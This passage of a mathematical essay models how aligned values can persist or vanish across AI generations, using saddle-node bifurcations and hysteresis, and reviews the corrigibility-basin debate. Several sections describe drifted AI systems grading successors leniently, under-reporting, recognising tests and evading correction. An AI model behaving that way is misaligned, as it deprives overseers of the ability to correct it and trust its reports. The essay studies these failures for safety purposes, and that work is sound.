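# Saddle-node and transcritical bifurcations as models of how aligned equilibria disappear across AI generations

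## Passing values from one AI generation to the next: the basic model

AI developers use existing AI systems to help build new ones. A current system may write training data for its successor, grade the successor's answers, search it for faults and write part of the code that trains it. An AI system's values, meaning the dispositions that determine what it pursues and what it refuses to do, can pass from one generation to the next in this way. Each step can introduce errors but also gives people a chance to find and remove them. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the extreme case in which AI systems do virtually all of the work of making their successors more capable and keeping them aligned, that is, faithful to the values people intended.

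Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of repeating processes, can be used to study whether errors accumulate or die out along the chain. An equilibrium is a state that the process reproduces from one step to the next. A chain of AI systems might have an equilibrium close to the intended values while people correct each generation firmly, and lose it when the correction weakens. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable equilibrium merges with an unstable one and both vanish. In a transcritical bifurcation, two equilibria meet and exchange stability, and both continue to exist. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrations; nobody has fitted them to data from real systems.

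### Fixed points, stability and basins

A generation is one cycle in which developers train and check an AI system, or a family of systems, and use it to help produce its successor. Let x be the deviation, the distance between a generation's values and the intended ones, with x = 0 meaning no difference. Let k be the correction strength, which measures how strongly human-directed checking and retraining pull the deviation back in each generation. The basic model assumes that these two numbers determine the deviation of the next generation:

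x(next) = F(x; k)

F stands for whatever rule turns one generation's deviation into the next generation's. The semicolon separates the quantity that changes every generation from the parameter, a setting that stays fixed while the process runs.

The rule F(x) = x², which has no connection to AI, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Starting from 0.9, repeated squaring gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. Starting from 1.1, it gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and 21.1. Only 0 and 1 stay the same when squared. They are the rule's fixed points, or equilibria, which are the values at which F(x) = x.

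Values near the fixed point 1 move away from it, while values near the fixed point 0 move toward it. Squaring a value a small distance e above 1 gives 1 + 2e + e². The last term is negligible when e is small, so the distance from 1 roughly doubles. A value at a small distance e from 0 moves to a distance of e², which is far smaller than e. In general, one step multiplies a small distance from a fixed point by roughly the slope of F at that point. The fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, because the distance shrinks, and unstable if the slope is above 1 or below −1, because the distance grows. When the slope is negative, successive values land on alternate sides of the fixed point.

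The Santa Fe Institute's *Basins with Tentacles* defines a basin of attraction as the set of starting points that arrive at the same end state. Its example is a pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts, so a single basin covers everything. Under repeated squaring, the basin of 0 among the positive numbers ends at 1, the unstable equilibrium. Values starting at 0.99 approach 0, while those starting at 1.01 grow without limit.

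The slope describes recovery from small disturbances only. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues argued that slope-based methods are too local to show how stable a state is under large disturbances, and proposed a measure related to the volume of the basin. If an equilibrium has a favorable slope but a narrow basin, a chain of AI systems near it would recover quickly from ordinary training errors, but one unusually bad generation could still push it out of the basin permanently.

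Changing k changes F, which usually shifts its fixed points only a little. A bifurcation is a value of k at which their number or stability changes. Saddle-node and transcritical bifurcations both occur when the slope of F at a fixed point reaches 1, the value at which small deviations from that point stop shrinking.

### What the two numbers could stand for

A developer could measure x as the share of test situations in which a system acts against its written specification, or as the average gap between the system's judgements and those of a human reference panel. The correction strength k would be the fraction of x that a round of auditing, review and retraining removes. It falls if the developer cuts review hours. It can also fall while those hours stay the same, if the next generation produces more work or work that is harder to judge.

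A single number x can't capture every relevant difference between systems. Two systems with x = 0.3 may deviate in different ways, one by flattering its users and the other by concealing its mistakes, and a method that corrects the flattery may do nothing about the concealment. Tests measure how a system behaves while being tested, which can differ from its underlying disposition. Competence also matters because a well-meaning system can still make a catastrophic choice, so Redwood Research requires the AI systems that take over alignment work to be wise and capable enough to manage the situation. The basic model also applies the same rule F to every generation, although the rule may change as systems grow more capable.

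With more variables, the edge of a basin also changes shape. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models learners who can build a skill or hand the work to an AI system. In this model, the edge of the basin is a curve through a saddle, an equilibrium that attracts from some directions and repels in others. With several skills, the curve becomes a surface. As the AI system's skill rises, the curve moves and more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. Changing a parameter can therefore shrink the basin of a good equilibrium long before it removes the equilibrium, and someone who watched only systems already at that equilibrium would see no change.

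### Correction in proportion to the deviation

Suppose that every generation adds the same constant push d, the deviation that would appear even if the previous generation had been perfectly aligned. Suppose also that correction removes a fixed fraction k of whatever deviation the previous generation had. The rule is then

x(next) = x + d − kx

Take d = 0.1 and k = 0.4. A chain that begins with perfect alignment goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.16, 0.196, 0.218 and 0.231. A chain that begins at x = 1 goes down to 0.7, 0.52, 0.412, 0.347 and 0.308. Both approach 0.25. At an equilibrium the push and the correction cancel, so that d = kx and the equilibrium deviation is

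x = d/k

Each generation multiplies the remaining distance from equilibrium by 1 − k, the slope of the rule. The equilibrium is stable for every k between 0 and 2. When k is above 1, each generation overshoots the equilibrium, and when k is above 2, the overshoots grow, but weakening correction never moves k into that range.

| Correction strength k | Equilibrium deviation (d = 0.1) | Slope 1 − k | Generations to close 90% of the distance |
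|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.95 | 45 |

Halving the correction doubles the equilibrium deviation, whatever the starting level. This is called smooth degradation because the deviation rises continuously as correction weakens. The rise can still be large. Lowering k from 0.4 to 0.3 adds about 0.08 to the equilibrium deviation, and lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.5. But a small enough cut in k always produces a small change in the equilibrium, so a developer who measures x has a chance to notice the trend. The damage is also reversible. If k falls to 0.1 and the deviation settles at 1, restoring k to 0.4 sends it back through 0.7 and 0.52 towards 0.25, the same equilibrium as before.

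No sudden loss can occur in this rule because it is a straight line. Every straight-line rule has the form F(x) = ax + b, and its fixed points solve (1 − a)x = b. If a ≠ 1, the equation has exactly one solution. If a = 1 and b ≠ 0, it has none. If a = 1 and b = 0, every x is a solution, so the equilibria form a continuous line and none is isolated. A straight-line rule therefore never has two isolated equilibria that could merge or exchange stability.

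The aligned equilibrium disappears when k reaches zero, because the deviation then grows by 0.1 per generation without limit. As k falls toward zero, the equilibrium moves continuously to larger deviations, reaching 10 at k = 0.01 and 100 at k = 0.001. A second equilibrium can exist only if the graph of F bends, as it does when correction becomes less effective at large deviations. Some published models of value drift also have straight-line graphs, so by the same algebra their equilibria cannot collide. The formula d/k is the baseline for judging any claim that alignment would fail abruptly.

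### Sudden in the parameter and sudden in time

"Sudden" can mean two things, and neither implies the other. A loss is sudden in the parameter if the equilibrium deviation jumps when k crosses a threshold, so that values of k just below and just above the threshold lead to very different end states. A change is sudden in time if x moves a long way within a few generations.

In the baseline model, the deviation can jump without any change in the equilibrium. If a botched training run adds 2 to one generation's deviation, the deviation then decays at the usual rate and the equilibrium stays where it was. An abrupt change in the parameter k can also have slow effects. If a developer cuts k from 0.4 to 0.1, the deviation rises from 0.25 to 0.325, 0.393 and 0.453 over the next three generations, and takes 22 generations to cover nine tenths of the distance to its new equilibrium.

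A process that starts near the boundary between two basins can take a long time to reach either end state. The push away from an unstable equilibrium is weak close to it, so a process can linger there and look settled. *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026) trained 100 non-interacting learning agents from random initial weights. About 70% reached one end state and 30% the other, but one agent, which began almost exactly on the boundary, had reached neither after 200,000 rounds of training. Under repeated squaring, for example, a value that starts at 0.9 falls below one half in three steps, while one that starts at 0.999 takes ten.

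A further complication is that the model measures time in AI generations rather than years. Redwood Research suggests that systems about as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times faster than people. If generations shorten accordingly, a drift that takes 22 generations could end before an institution has finished reviewing the first one.

### The claim of a broad basin

The idea that alignment might correct itself across generations entered AI safety as an informal argument. In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) claimed that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as remaining amenable to correction, shutdown or modification. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for a system that helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control.

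Christiano observes that an agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its preferences. If it holds a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion persists, and may grow when later agents pass on their values badly. This is the case k = 0 in the baseline model. A corrigible agent, however, prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it doesn't know those preferences exactly, it can know that the overseer would want its approximation of them to improve. It therefore works to reduce the error in its successor, which corresponds to k > 0, with the AI system itself carrying out part of the human-directed correction. A neighbourhood of starting points then leads to the same place. Christiano compares such a chain to walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas the usual fear is that it resembles walking on a balance beam.

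Christiano argues that the pull would survive as the systems grow more capable because it depends on easy judgements. An agent does not need a precise model of a person to predict that the person objects to being misled, or wants the machine to stop when they press the off button, and a smarter agent should predict this better. He makes an exception for an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it believes it shares with the overseer. In that case, a slight divergence in goals makes the two adversaries, and the basin has almost no width.

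Taken literally, Christiano's picture cannot be the linear baseline. The baseline corrects deviations of any size, so its basin is the whole number line. Christiano's basin has an edge, because he writes that the systems will manage their own drift "unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility". He also grants that some perturbations that look small in the space of possible minds would make a system lose its corrigibility, and he says the engineering task is to keep likely successors away from them. A rule that corrects small deviations but fails on large ones is nonlinear.

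Redwood Research has extended the idea into a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems start out aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems they create are more so. Redwood is confident that something like this exists, but leaves open how it works and how hard it is to enter. It also considers how much research effort is needed to keep a given level of capability inside the basin, relative to the effort needed to reach that capability at all. This ratio might be negligible, or ten to one. If it is high and a competitor sets the pace, a chain of AI generations may leave the basin because nobody could spare the effort for a correction that would have worked.

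### Whose values lie at the bottom

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, pointed out that the overseer may also be wrong. People give too much weight to the ideology of their day, reward moral certainty and prefer advisers who agree with them. A corrigible AI system and such an overseer together form an agent with a distorted version of the values the overseer would hold on reflection. To conclude that the arrangement is safe, one needs a second basin, around those better values, that draws the pair towards them. But this basin would also draw in an AI system that tried to learn human values directly and got them slightly wrong, which would reduce the special advantage Christiano claimed for corrigibility.

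A small change to the baseline makes Dai's point exact. Let the overseers' own values lie at a distance h from the right ones, and let correction pull towards h:

x(next) = x + d − k(x − h)

The equilibrium is now h + d/k. With h = 0.3 and d = 0.1, raising k from 0.4 to 1 lowers the equilibrium from 0.55 to 0.4. Stronger correction reduces the error that training introduces, but not the overseers' error. If the AI systems also influence what their overseers want, h changes between generations and the model needs a second equation.

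In the discussion of Dai's essay, Abram Demski guessed that the basin is broad if people are appropriately careful, meaning very thick along some dimensions and very thin along others. A system could eliminate errors faster than it introduced them if it had sound principles for noticing mistakes in its own reasoning, but might not if those principles were bad. Dai doubted that humanity would take the care required. Another commenter defended Christiano by noting that every successor in a corrigible chain refers back to the same overseers, who change little in the meantime, so the overseers' error does not compound. This corresponds to a constant h in the equation above, which answers the worry about accumulation but does not establish how large h is.

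*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* is more hopeful than either. It argues that any sufficiently capable agent that starts close enough to full alignment will work out that it ought to keep learning what people value, and will converge to full alignment. Its first condition is that the agent be willing to update its own goals, which is much of what is in dispute. Another comment on Dai's essay concerns the definition of x. The commenter knows no way to identify a person's true values except as the place where careful reflection tends to end up. If reflection can end in several places, x = 0 is not a unique point, and the deviation is defined only relative to a chosen endpoint.

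### Gillen's objection

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025) disputes the basin's pull toward corrigibility. Gillen takes the basin to be an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a fault, understand it and fix it. He argues that this process needs detectable faults, so it will fix those quickly and then stop, leaving the important faults in place.

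His illustration is a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake and must deliver a cargo ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests expose leaks and drag, but predicting what a storm does to corroded bolts requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI system, the ocean is the situation after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about why it does what it does. Developers have no theory of how that situation differs from the one they test in. Training makes the problem worse, because the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which may remove the cause or may only teach the system to pass the test.

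The baseline can represent part of this if the deviation has two components. Suppose tests detect one component, which receives a push of 0.09 per generation and is corrected with k = 0.4, but miss the other, which receives a push of 0.01 and no correction. The visible component settles at 0.225. The hidden one reaches 0.2 after 20 generations and 0.5 after 50, while every measurement shows a stable equilibrium. Gillen's cases are often worse, because the hidden flaw may be present from the start and have no effect until conditions change. That amounts to a change in F, which no record of past values of x would predict.

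Christiano had conceded part of this in 2017, stating that his argument applied mostly to situations like those in training and that learned corrigibility does not by itself protect against unreliable behaviour elsewhere. He expected developers to fill this gap with adversarial training, searching for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training against them. Gillen considers a slow version that continues while the system takes on real research, but he expects little from it because a system of above-human ability that came to prefer not to be corrected would recognise the tests. He concludes that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail".

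*Corrigibility Scales to Value Alignment*, a reply from January 2026, argues that this shows alignment is hard, not that corrigibility is worse than the alternatives. It adds that overseers should get better at correction as their assistants become more able, so k might rise over the generations. Gillen's essay had already addressed the second point, arguing that before the conditions change, the assistant can only speculate about the coming failures, as the researchers do.

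The best reply came from a commenter on Gillen's essay, who asked why there could not be a middle ground where the system begins to meet the new conditions, notices that something in it is not as intended, and reports this while it still wants to. Gillen agreed that such cases exist. A system that defers to its overseer only while it believes the overseer knows more might lose that belief gradually and give warning. But he thought most cases were more abrupt, because an agent that examines a habit and does not endorse it usually realizes this at once. The commenter answered that people often take years to change a habit they have stopped endorsing, and that people who lose a religious faith tend to lose it in stages. Gillen thought the comparison to losing faith was decent, but added that a stage can consist of a long unacknowledged build-up followed by a crisis.

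The disagreement is therefore largely about how suddenly hidden flaws emerge. If a flaw emerges over several generations, correction can act on it, and the basin picture remains useful. If it emerges within one generation, k is effectively zero when it matters. Gillen bases his confidence on working through hypothetical designs and counting the flaws that would pass every test, a method he admits is hard to apply without bias. The commenter's examples come from human psychology. Neither Gillen nor the commenter offers a measurement of how fast such changes happen in AI systems, and without one, "near guaranteed" is stronger than the argument supports.

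## How the aligned equilibrium can merge with an unstable one and vanish

The baseline model removes the same fraction of any deviation, so it cannot represent the edge of Christiano's basin. There are practical reasons to expect such an edge as well. AI systems that help to check their successors may grade more leniently, or report less, as their own values drift further. Human reviewers who depend on those reports would then lose their grip too. So suppose that correction works well on small deviations and badly on large ones:

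x(next) = x + d − kx/(1 + x²)

Only the last term is new. Correction now removes a fraction k/(1 + x²) of the deviation, instead of the baseline's k. This fraction is 99% of k at x = 0.1, 80% at x = 0.5, 50% at x = 1, 20% at x = 2 and 10% at x = 3. The formula is an illustration with convenient algebra, and nobody has measured how the strength of real correction changes with deviation.

The formula also sets the unit of x, because x = 1 is the deviation at which correction has become half as effective. If a developer measures deviation as the share of test situations in which a system breaks its specification, and correction becomes half as effective when that share is 10%, then x = 1 means 10% and x = 3 means 30%.

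Correction could instead get stronger as the deviation grows. Large faults are easier to notice than small ones, and a developer may retrain much harder after a public scandal. The model in this section does not describe that kind of correction.

### Two equilibria in place of one

The fraction removed falls steadily as x grows, but the amount removed, kx/(1 + x²), first rises and then falls. With k = 0.4, this amount is 0.16 at x = 0.5, peaks at 0.2 at x = 1, and then falls to 0.16 at x = 2, 0.12 at x = 3 and 0.094 at x = 4. Near perfect alignment, there is little deviation to remove, so a constant push of d = 0.1 exceeds the correction and x rises. Over a wide middle range, the correction exceeds the push and x falls. Somewhere between x = 3 and x = 4, the push becomes larger again, and x rises.

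The equilibria are the points where the two are equal, so that d = kx/(1 + x²). Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, dx² − kx + d = 0, with the solutions

x = [k ± √(k² − 4d²)]/(2d)

The slope of the rule is 1 − k(1 − x²)/(1 + x²)², which is less than 1 below x = 1 and more than 1 above it. The two solutions multiply to 1, so one lies on each side of x = 1. The smaller is therefore the stable, aligned equilibrium, and the larger is the unstable one that marks the edge of its basin of attraction.

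| Correction strength k (d = 0.1) | Aligned equilibrium | Slope there | Unstable equilibrium | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 3.73 | 3.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 2.62 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At k = 0.4 the new model hardly differs from the baseline near the intended values. Its aligned equilibrium is at 0.27, compared with 0.25 in the baseline, and a chain that starts at 0 approaches it through 0.1, 0.16, 0.198 and 0.222. The models differ more clearly far from the intended values. In the new model, a chain that starts at 3.5 moves back toward alignment, but by less than 0.006 in the first generation, and a chain that starts at 4 drifts away about as slowly.

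The two equilibria approach each other as k falls. Since their product is 1, any rise in the aligned equilibrium forces the unstable one down. They meet at x = 1 when the square root in the formula is zero, which happens at

k = 2d

The same threshold can be derived without the quadratic. Correction removes at most k/2 per generation, so when k/2 is smaller than d, correction cannot balance the push at any deviation. At k = 0.19, correction removes at most 0.095, and the deviation rises every generation, by 0.005 at x = 1 and by 0.081 at x = 10. The baseline still has a stable equilibrium at 0.53 for the same k.

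Because the threshold depends on the ratio of k to d, a developer can reach it without reducing correction. If k stays at 0.4 while a new training method doubles the constant push d to 0.2, the aligned equilibrium moves to x = 1, and any further increase in d would eliminate it. The threshold also depends on how far a system can drift before correction weakens. Suppose the strength of correction per unit of deviation falls by half at a deviation of s instead of 1, so that the last term becomes kx/(1 + (x/s)²). The threshold is then k = 2d/s. With d at 0.1, better methods for correcting badly drifted systems could raise s from 1 to 2 and lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, even if they made no difference to small errors.

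### The basin shrinks before it disappears

The last column of the table shows how far a single generation can go wrong before the chain fails to return to the aligned equilibrium. Suppose, as in the baseline example, that a botched training run adds 2 to one generation's deviation. With k = 0.4, the deviation rises to 2.27, which is inside the basin, and the chain returns to 0.27. With k = 0.25, it rises to 2.5, beyond the unstable equilibrium at 2. The next generation is at 2.51, and the deviation keeps rising even though k has not changed and the aligned equilibrium still exists.

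Some ecologists call the size of a basin the "resilience" of the state inside it (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001, *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*). In the model above, lowering k from 0.4 to 0.25 moves the aligned equilibrium by only 0.23 but reduces its distance to the basin's edge by 1.96.

### The saddle-node normal form

The merger at k = 2d is a saddle-node bifurcation. The name comes from models with two or more variables, in which the unstable equilibrium is a saddle and the stable one is a node. Mathematicians also call it a fold. Every fold has the same shape close to the threshold, which we can see by reducing the model to a simpler rule.

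Write y = x − 1 for the distance from the point where the equilibria meet. Near that point, x/(1 + x²) is approximately 1/2 − y²/4. At x = 1.1, for example, the exact value is 0.4977 and the approximation gives 0.4975. Substituting this into the model gives

y(next) ≈ y + (d − k/2) + (k/4)y²

A change of units removes the remaining constants. With z = (k/4)y and m = (k/4)(d − k/2), the rule becomes

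z(next) = z + m + z²

This is the normal form of the saddle-node bifurcation. Its fixed points satisfy z² = −m. When m is negative, which here means k is above 2d, there are two fixed points, −√(−m) and +√(−m). The slope of the rule is 1 + 2z, so the lower one is stable and the upper one is unstable. At m = 0 they merge at z = 0, where the slope is exactly 1. When m is positive, there are no real fixed points, and z rises in every generation.

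Translated back into x, the two equilibria near the threshold lie at about

x ≈ 1 ± √((k − 2d)/d)

At k = 0.201 this gives 0.90 and 1.10, close to the exact 0.905 and 1.105. The formula is accurate only near the threshold. At k = 0.4 it puts the aligned equilibrium at −0.41, which isn't a possible deviation.

The square root comes from the shape of the graph of net change per generation, push minus correction, against x. Near x = 1 the graph is a shallow bowl, and the equilibria are the two points where its sides cross zero. Raising k above the threshold of 2d lowers the bottom of the bowl in proportion. Because the bottom is curved, the bowl's half-width grows with the square root of its depth below zero, so the equilibria separate quickly once k exceeds 2d. As k falls back toward 2d, they approach each other faster and faster until they meet.

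| k | Distance of k from the threshold | Distance of the aligned equilibrium from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.270 |
| 0.201 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 0.2001 | 0.0001 | 0.031 |

Each time k gets ten times closer to the threshold, the equilibrium gets only about three times closer to the meeting point. The last 0.001 cut in correction strength, from 0.201 to 0.2, therefore moves the equilibrium by 0.095. In the baseline, a cut of the same size moves it by 0.0025, almost forty times less.

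Near the threshold, the slope at the aligned equilibrium also follows a square root. It is about 1 − √(d(k − 2d)), and it reaches 1 as the equilibria merge. Each generation removes a fraction of a small disturbance equal to 1 minus the slope. This fraction is 32% at k = 0.4, 12% at k = 0.25, and about 1% at k = 0.201.

### When a fold occurs

Three conditions are enough for a fold in a smooth rule F(x; k). First, for some value of k, the rule has a fixed point where its slope is 1. Second, the second derivative of F with respect to x is not zero there, so the graph bends. Third, the derivative of F with respect to k is not zero there, so a small change in k raises or lowers the graph. Near that point, a smooth change of variables then turns the rule into z + m + z² or its mirror image z + m − z². The weakening-grip model meets all three conditions at x = 1 and k = 0.2, where the slope is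 1, the second derivative is 0.1 and the derivative with respect to k is −1/2.

The exact formula k/(1 + x²) therefore does not matter much. If the true loss of grip had a slightly different shape, the threshold would move a little, but the equilibria would still merge, with the gap between them shrinking as the square root of the distance to the threshold. However, the conditions apply only near the merger. Where the chain goes afterwards depends on the rule at large deviations.

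If the second condition fails, two equilibria need not merge at all. The baseline is a straight line and never bends. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has an equation of the same kind, although it is about the upkeep of alignment. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the degree of alignment τ lies between 0 and 1 and changes at the rate

T − τ(T + D)

where T is the effort that goes into verification and D is the pressure of drift. The only steady state is T/(T + D). If D is 0.1, cutting T from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers alignment from 0.8 to 0.5, and cutting it to 0.01 lowers alignment to 0.09. This is a severe loss with no threshold in it. Alignment decays all the way to zero only when verification stops completely. That a system needs constant upkeep is therefore not enough to produce a fold, since in this model verification grips as well at low alignment as at high.

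If the third condition fails, changing k has no effect on the graph at the critical point. This can happen when perfect alignment reproduces itself at every correction strength k, so that x = 0 is always an equilibrium. This equilibrium cannot vanish in a fold, but it can become unstable while another equilibrium becomes stable.

The conditions carry over to models with more variables. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has two, a person's fluid reasoning and their knowledge, each of which supports the other. In one version, AI use weakens what reasoning contributes to knowledge. Knowledge declines and supports reasoning less, so reasoning declines too. A parameter amplifies the influence of AI use. Between 8.84 and 11.98, a stable equilibrium and a saddle coexist, and at 11.98 they merge. Past that value, the model has no equilibrium with both abilities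 above zero. As the parameter nears 11.98, recovery from small disturbances slows in roughly the square-root pattern. The model concerns human cognition, not the values of AI systems, and its fold is a property of its equations, not a finding about people. But the fold arises because each ability declines when the other does, without a term like k/(1 + x²) that explicitly weakens correction as deviation grows. An AI developer whose overseers and systems depended on each other in a similar way could therefore face a fold even if each check worked equally well at every deviation.

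### Independent correction and the drifted equilibrium

Below the threshold, the deviation in the weakening-grip model grows without limit. This is unrealistic, if only because a share of test situations can't exceed 100%. Some checks should also keep working on badly drifted systems. A fixed set of tests with answers written in advance does not depend on an AI system's honesty about its successor, and neither do lawsuits from people it has harmed. Let such independent correction remove a constant fraction e of the deviation in each generation:

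x(next) = x + d − ex − kx/(1 + x²)

With e = 0.01, the added correction is much weaker than k but never fades. If k falls to zero, the deviation now stops at d/e = 10. In the example where x = 1 means 10% of test situations, the system would then break its specification in all of them.

With k = 0.2, the total removed by both kinds of correction rises to 0.11 near x = 1, falls to 0.087 near x = 4, where the weakening part is much less effective, and then rises again because the independent part keeps growing with x. This total balances a push of 0.1 at three deviations. The outer two are stable, one near the intended values and the other, the drifted equilibrium, far from them.

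Finding the equilibria for a given k means solving a cubic equation. It is easier to choose a deviation x and ask which k would make it an equilibrium:

k = (d − ex)(1 + x²)/x

As x increases from zero, the required k falls to a minimum of 0.179 at x = 1.14, rises to a maximum of 0.260 at x = 4.78, and falls again to zero at x = 10. These turning points are the two larger solutions of x³ − 5x² + 5 = 0, and each is a fold. The equilibrium is unstable between them.

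| Correction strength k (d = 0.1, e = 0.01) | Aligned equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Drifted equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.36 | none | none |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 3.69 | 5.84 |
| 0.22 | 0.57 | 2.57 | 6.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 7.32 |
| 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 7.70 |
| 0.17 | none | none | 7.88 |

Independent correction helps by lowering the threshold at which the aligned equilibrium vanishes, from 0.2 to 0.179. When k is high enough, it also removes the drifted equilibrium, so a chain returns to alignment from any starting point. If e were above about 0.019, the jump would disappear.

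### Why restoring the old correction is not enough

Suppose a developer starts with k = 0.30 and lowers it slowly, giving the chain time to settle at each step. The deviation rises from 0.36 to 0.68 at k = 0.20 and to 1.00 at k = 0.18. Just below 0.179, the aligned equilibrium, by then at 1.14, merges with the unstable one and disappears. The deviation then climbs towards 7.7, the only equilibrium left, and how many generations this takes depends on how far k is below the threshold.

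The developer notices and raises the correction strength k back to 0.18, but the deviation settles at 7.70. At k = 0.20 it settles at 7.32, although it stayed at 0.68 at the same k when k was being lowered. At k = 0.25 it is still 5.84. The drifted equilibrium merges with the unstable one, at x = 4.78, only when k passes 0.260, and the deviation then falls to about 0.44. Recovery therefore takes 46% more correction than preventing the loss would have taken.

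This dependence on the path is hysteresis, which differs from delay. A slow system eventually reaches the right state, but a chain at the drifted equilibrium with k = 0.20 will stay there however many generations pass, because that equilibrium is stable.

This is because k has little effect at a large deviation. At x = 7.7, the fraction k/(1 + x²) is about a sixtieth of k. Independent correction cancels 0.077 of the push of 0.1 at that point, and human-directed correction cancels only 0.023. The developer is adding effort to checks that the drift has already made ineffective. Near the aligned equilibrium, those checks provide almost all the correction, so a much smaller k would have been enough to keep the system there.

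The developer can also recover without permanently increasing k by lowering the deviation itself, for instance by discarding the recent generations and restarting from an older system. The restart must begin below the unstable equilibrium, which is at x = 2 when k = 0.20. At that k, a restart at x = 1.9 leads back to 0.68, and one at x = 2.1 leads back to 7.32. Likewise, if k fell to 0.17 and the developer catches the drift early enough to restore k to 0.20 while x is still below 2, the chain recovers. A restart doesn't help if k stays below 0.179, because the deviation will climb again from any starting point.

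People have tried both remedies in shallow lakes. Scheffer and colleagues describe lakes that stay clear while the inflow of nutrients rises, then abruptly turn murky and lose their underwater plants, which had helped keep the water clear enough for them to grow. Reducing the nutrients to their level just before the collapse is often not enough, and the water clears only at substantially lower levels. However, whole-lake experiments have shown that a temporary, drastic removal of fish can return a lake to its clear state permanently if the nutrient level is not too high. The fish stir up sediment and eat the animals that graze on algae. Scheffer and colleagues call this removal "shock therapy". In the model, it corresponds to moving x across the unstable equilibrium without changing the parameters, and the limit on nutrients corresponds to the requirement that k be above 0.179.

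The same review warns that a system on a stable branch shows little change before it switches. This is only partly right for the weakening-grip model, where the change is small only compared with the jump to 7.7 that follows. As k falls from 0.30 to 0.18, the aligned equilibrium nearly triples, from 0.36 to 1.00. With a purely proportional correction and the same k and e, it would rise only from 0.32 to 0.53. A developer with good measurements could notice the excess.

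### The same equation in a forest

The equilibrium condition of this model is much older than the worry about AI systems. Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, used it to explain outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips the conifer forests of eastern North America. Their budworm population grows until food runs out, while birds and parasites hold it down. In rescaled units, with u for the density of budworm, a population above zero is in equilibrium when

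R(1 − u/Q) = u/(1 + u²)

The left side is growth per insect, and the right side is the rate at which predators kill each one. Dividing the AI model's equilibrium condition by k gives this equation, with u = x, R = d/k and Q = d/e. The match covers only these equilibria, because a forest without budworm stays that way, whereas the constant push d makes a perfectly aligned system deviate in the next generation.

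The budworm model gives a concrete example of how control can weaken. When budworm are rare, birds find them only by chance. As budworm become more common, the birds learn to search for them, and the risk to each caterpillar rises. But a bird can eat only so much, and territorial behaviour limits the number of birds, so beyond a certain density the total number eaten stops rising and the risk to each caterpillar falls. In the AI model, the limited resource could be reviewers' attention. But a fixed number of reviewers who can each correct only so many faults would produce a total correction that levels off, whereas the formula in this section makes the stronger assumption that total correction falls at large deviations.

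As the forest matures, R rises until the low equilibrium, where predators control the budworm, merges with the unstable one. The population then jumps to a level that only the food supply limits. An outbreak ends when the insects have destroyed so much foliage that R falls below a second, lower threshold. Ludwig and colleagues showed that when Q is very large, the upward jump happens at R = 1/2. In the AI model, this corresponds to k = 2d, the threshold without independent correction.

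Their formulas also show that the hysteresis widens as Q grows. The AI example has Q = 10, and its two thresholds differ by a factor of 1.46. Ludwig and colleagues estimated Q at 302 for the budworm from detailed field data. At that value the upward jump comes at R ≈ 0.50 and the downward one at R ≈ 0.013, a factor of about 38. When Q is large, the second limit (food for the budworm, independent correction for the AI systems) takes effect only at very large populations or deviations. If e in the AI model were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the aligned equilibrium would vanish at k = 0.198, and recovery would need k above 2.5. Since k = 1 already removes all of a small deviation in one generation, no plausible strengthening of the same checks would reverse the loss. The developer would have to restart from an older system or find a form of correction that works on systems that have drifted.

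The model has fared less well as an account of real budworm. *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm (Lepidoptera: Tortricidae) Population Ecology* (Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues, 2016) describes how a reanalysis of field data in the 1980s challenged the idea of two stable population levels. The records seemed to show long quiet periods at a low equilibrium between outbreaks when plotted on an ordinary scale, but a logarithmic scale showed that the population was changing steadily throughout. The rival explanation is a slow oscillation between the budworm and its natural enemies, which requires neither a fold nor an outside trigger. The paper reports support for parts of both accounts and no broad consensus after more than 65 years of intensive research. A record of AI generations that stayed near the intended values for a while and then moved away would be open to the same dispute. To identify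 a fold, a developer would have to show that two different end states exist at the same correction strength, for example by starting otherwise identical chains at different deviations.

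## How the aligned equilibrium can hand its stability to another one

Without the constant push, a perfectly aligned generation can produce a perfectly aligned successor. The aligned equilibrium then stays at x = 0, and weakening the correction can only transfer its stability to another equilibrium.

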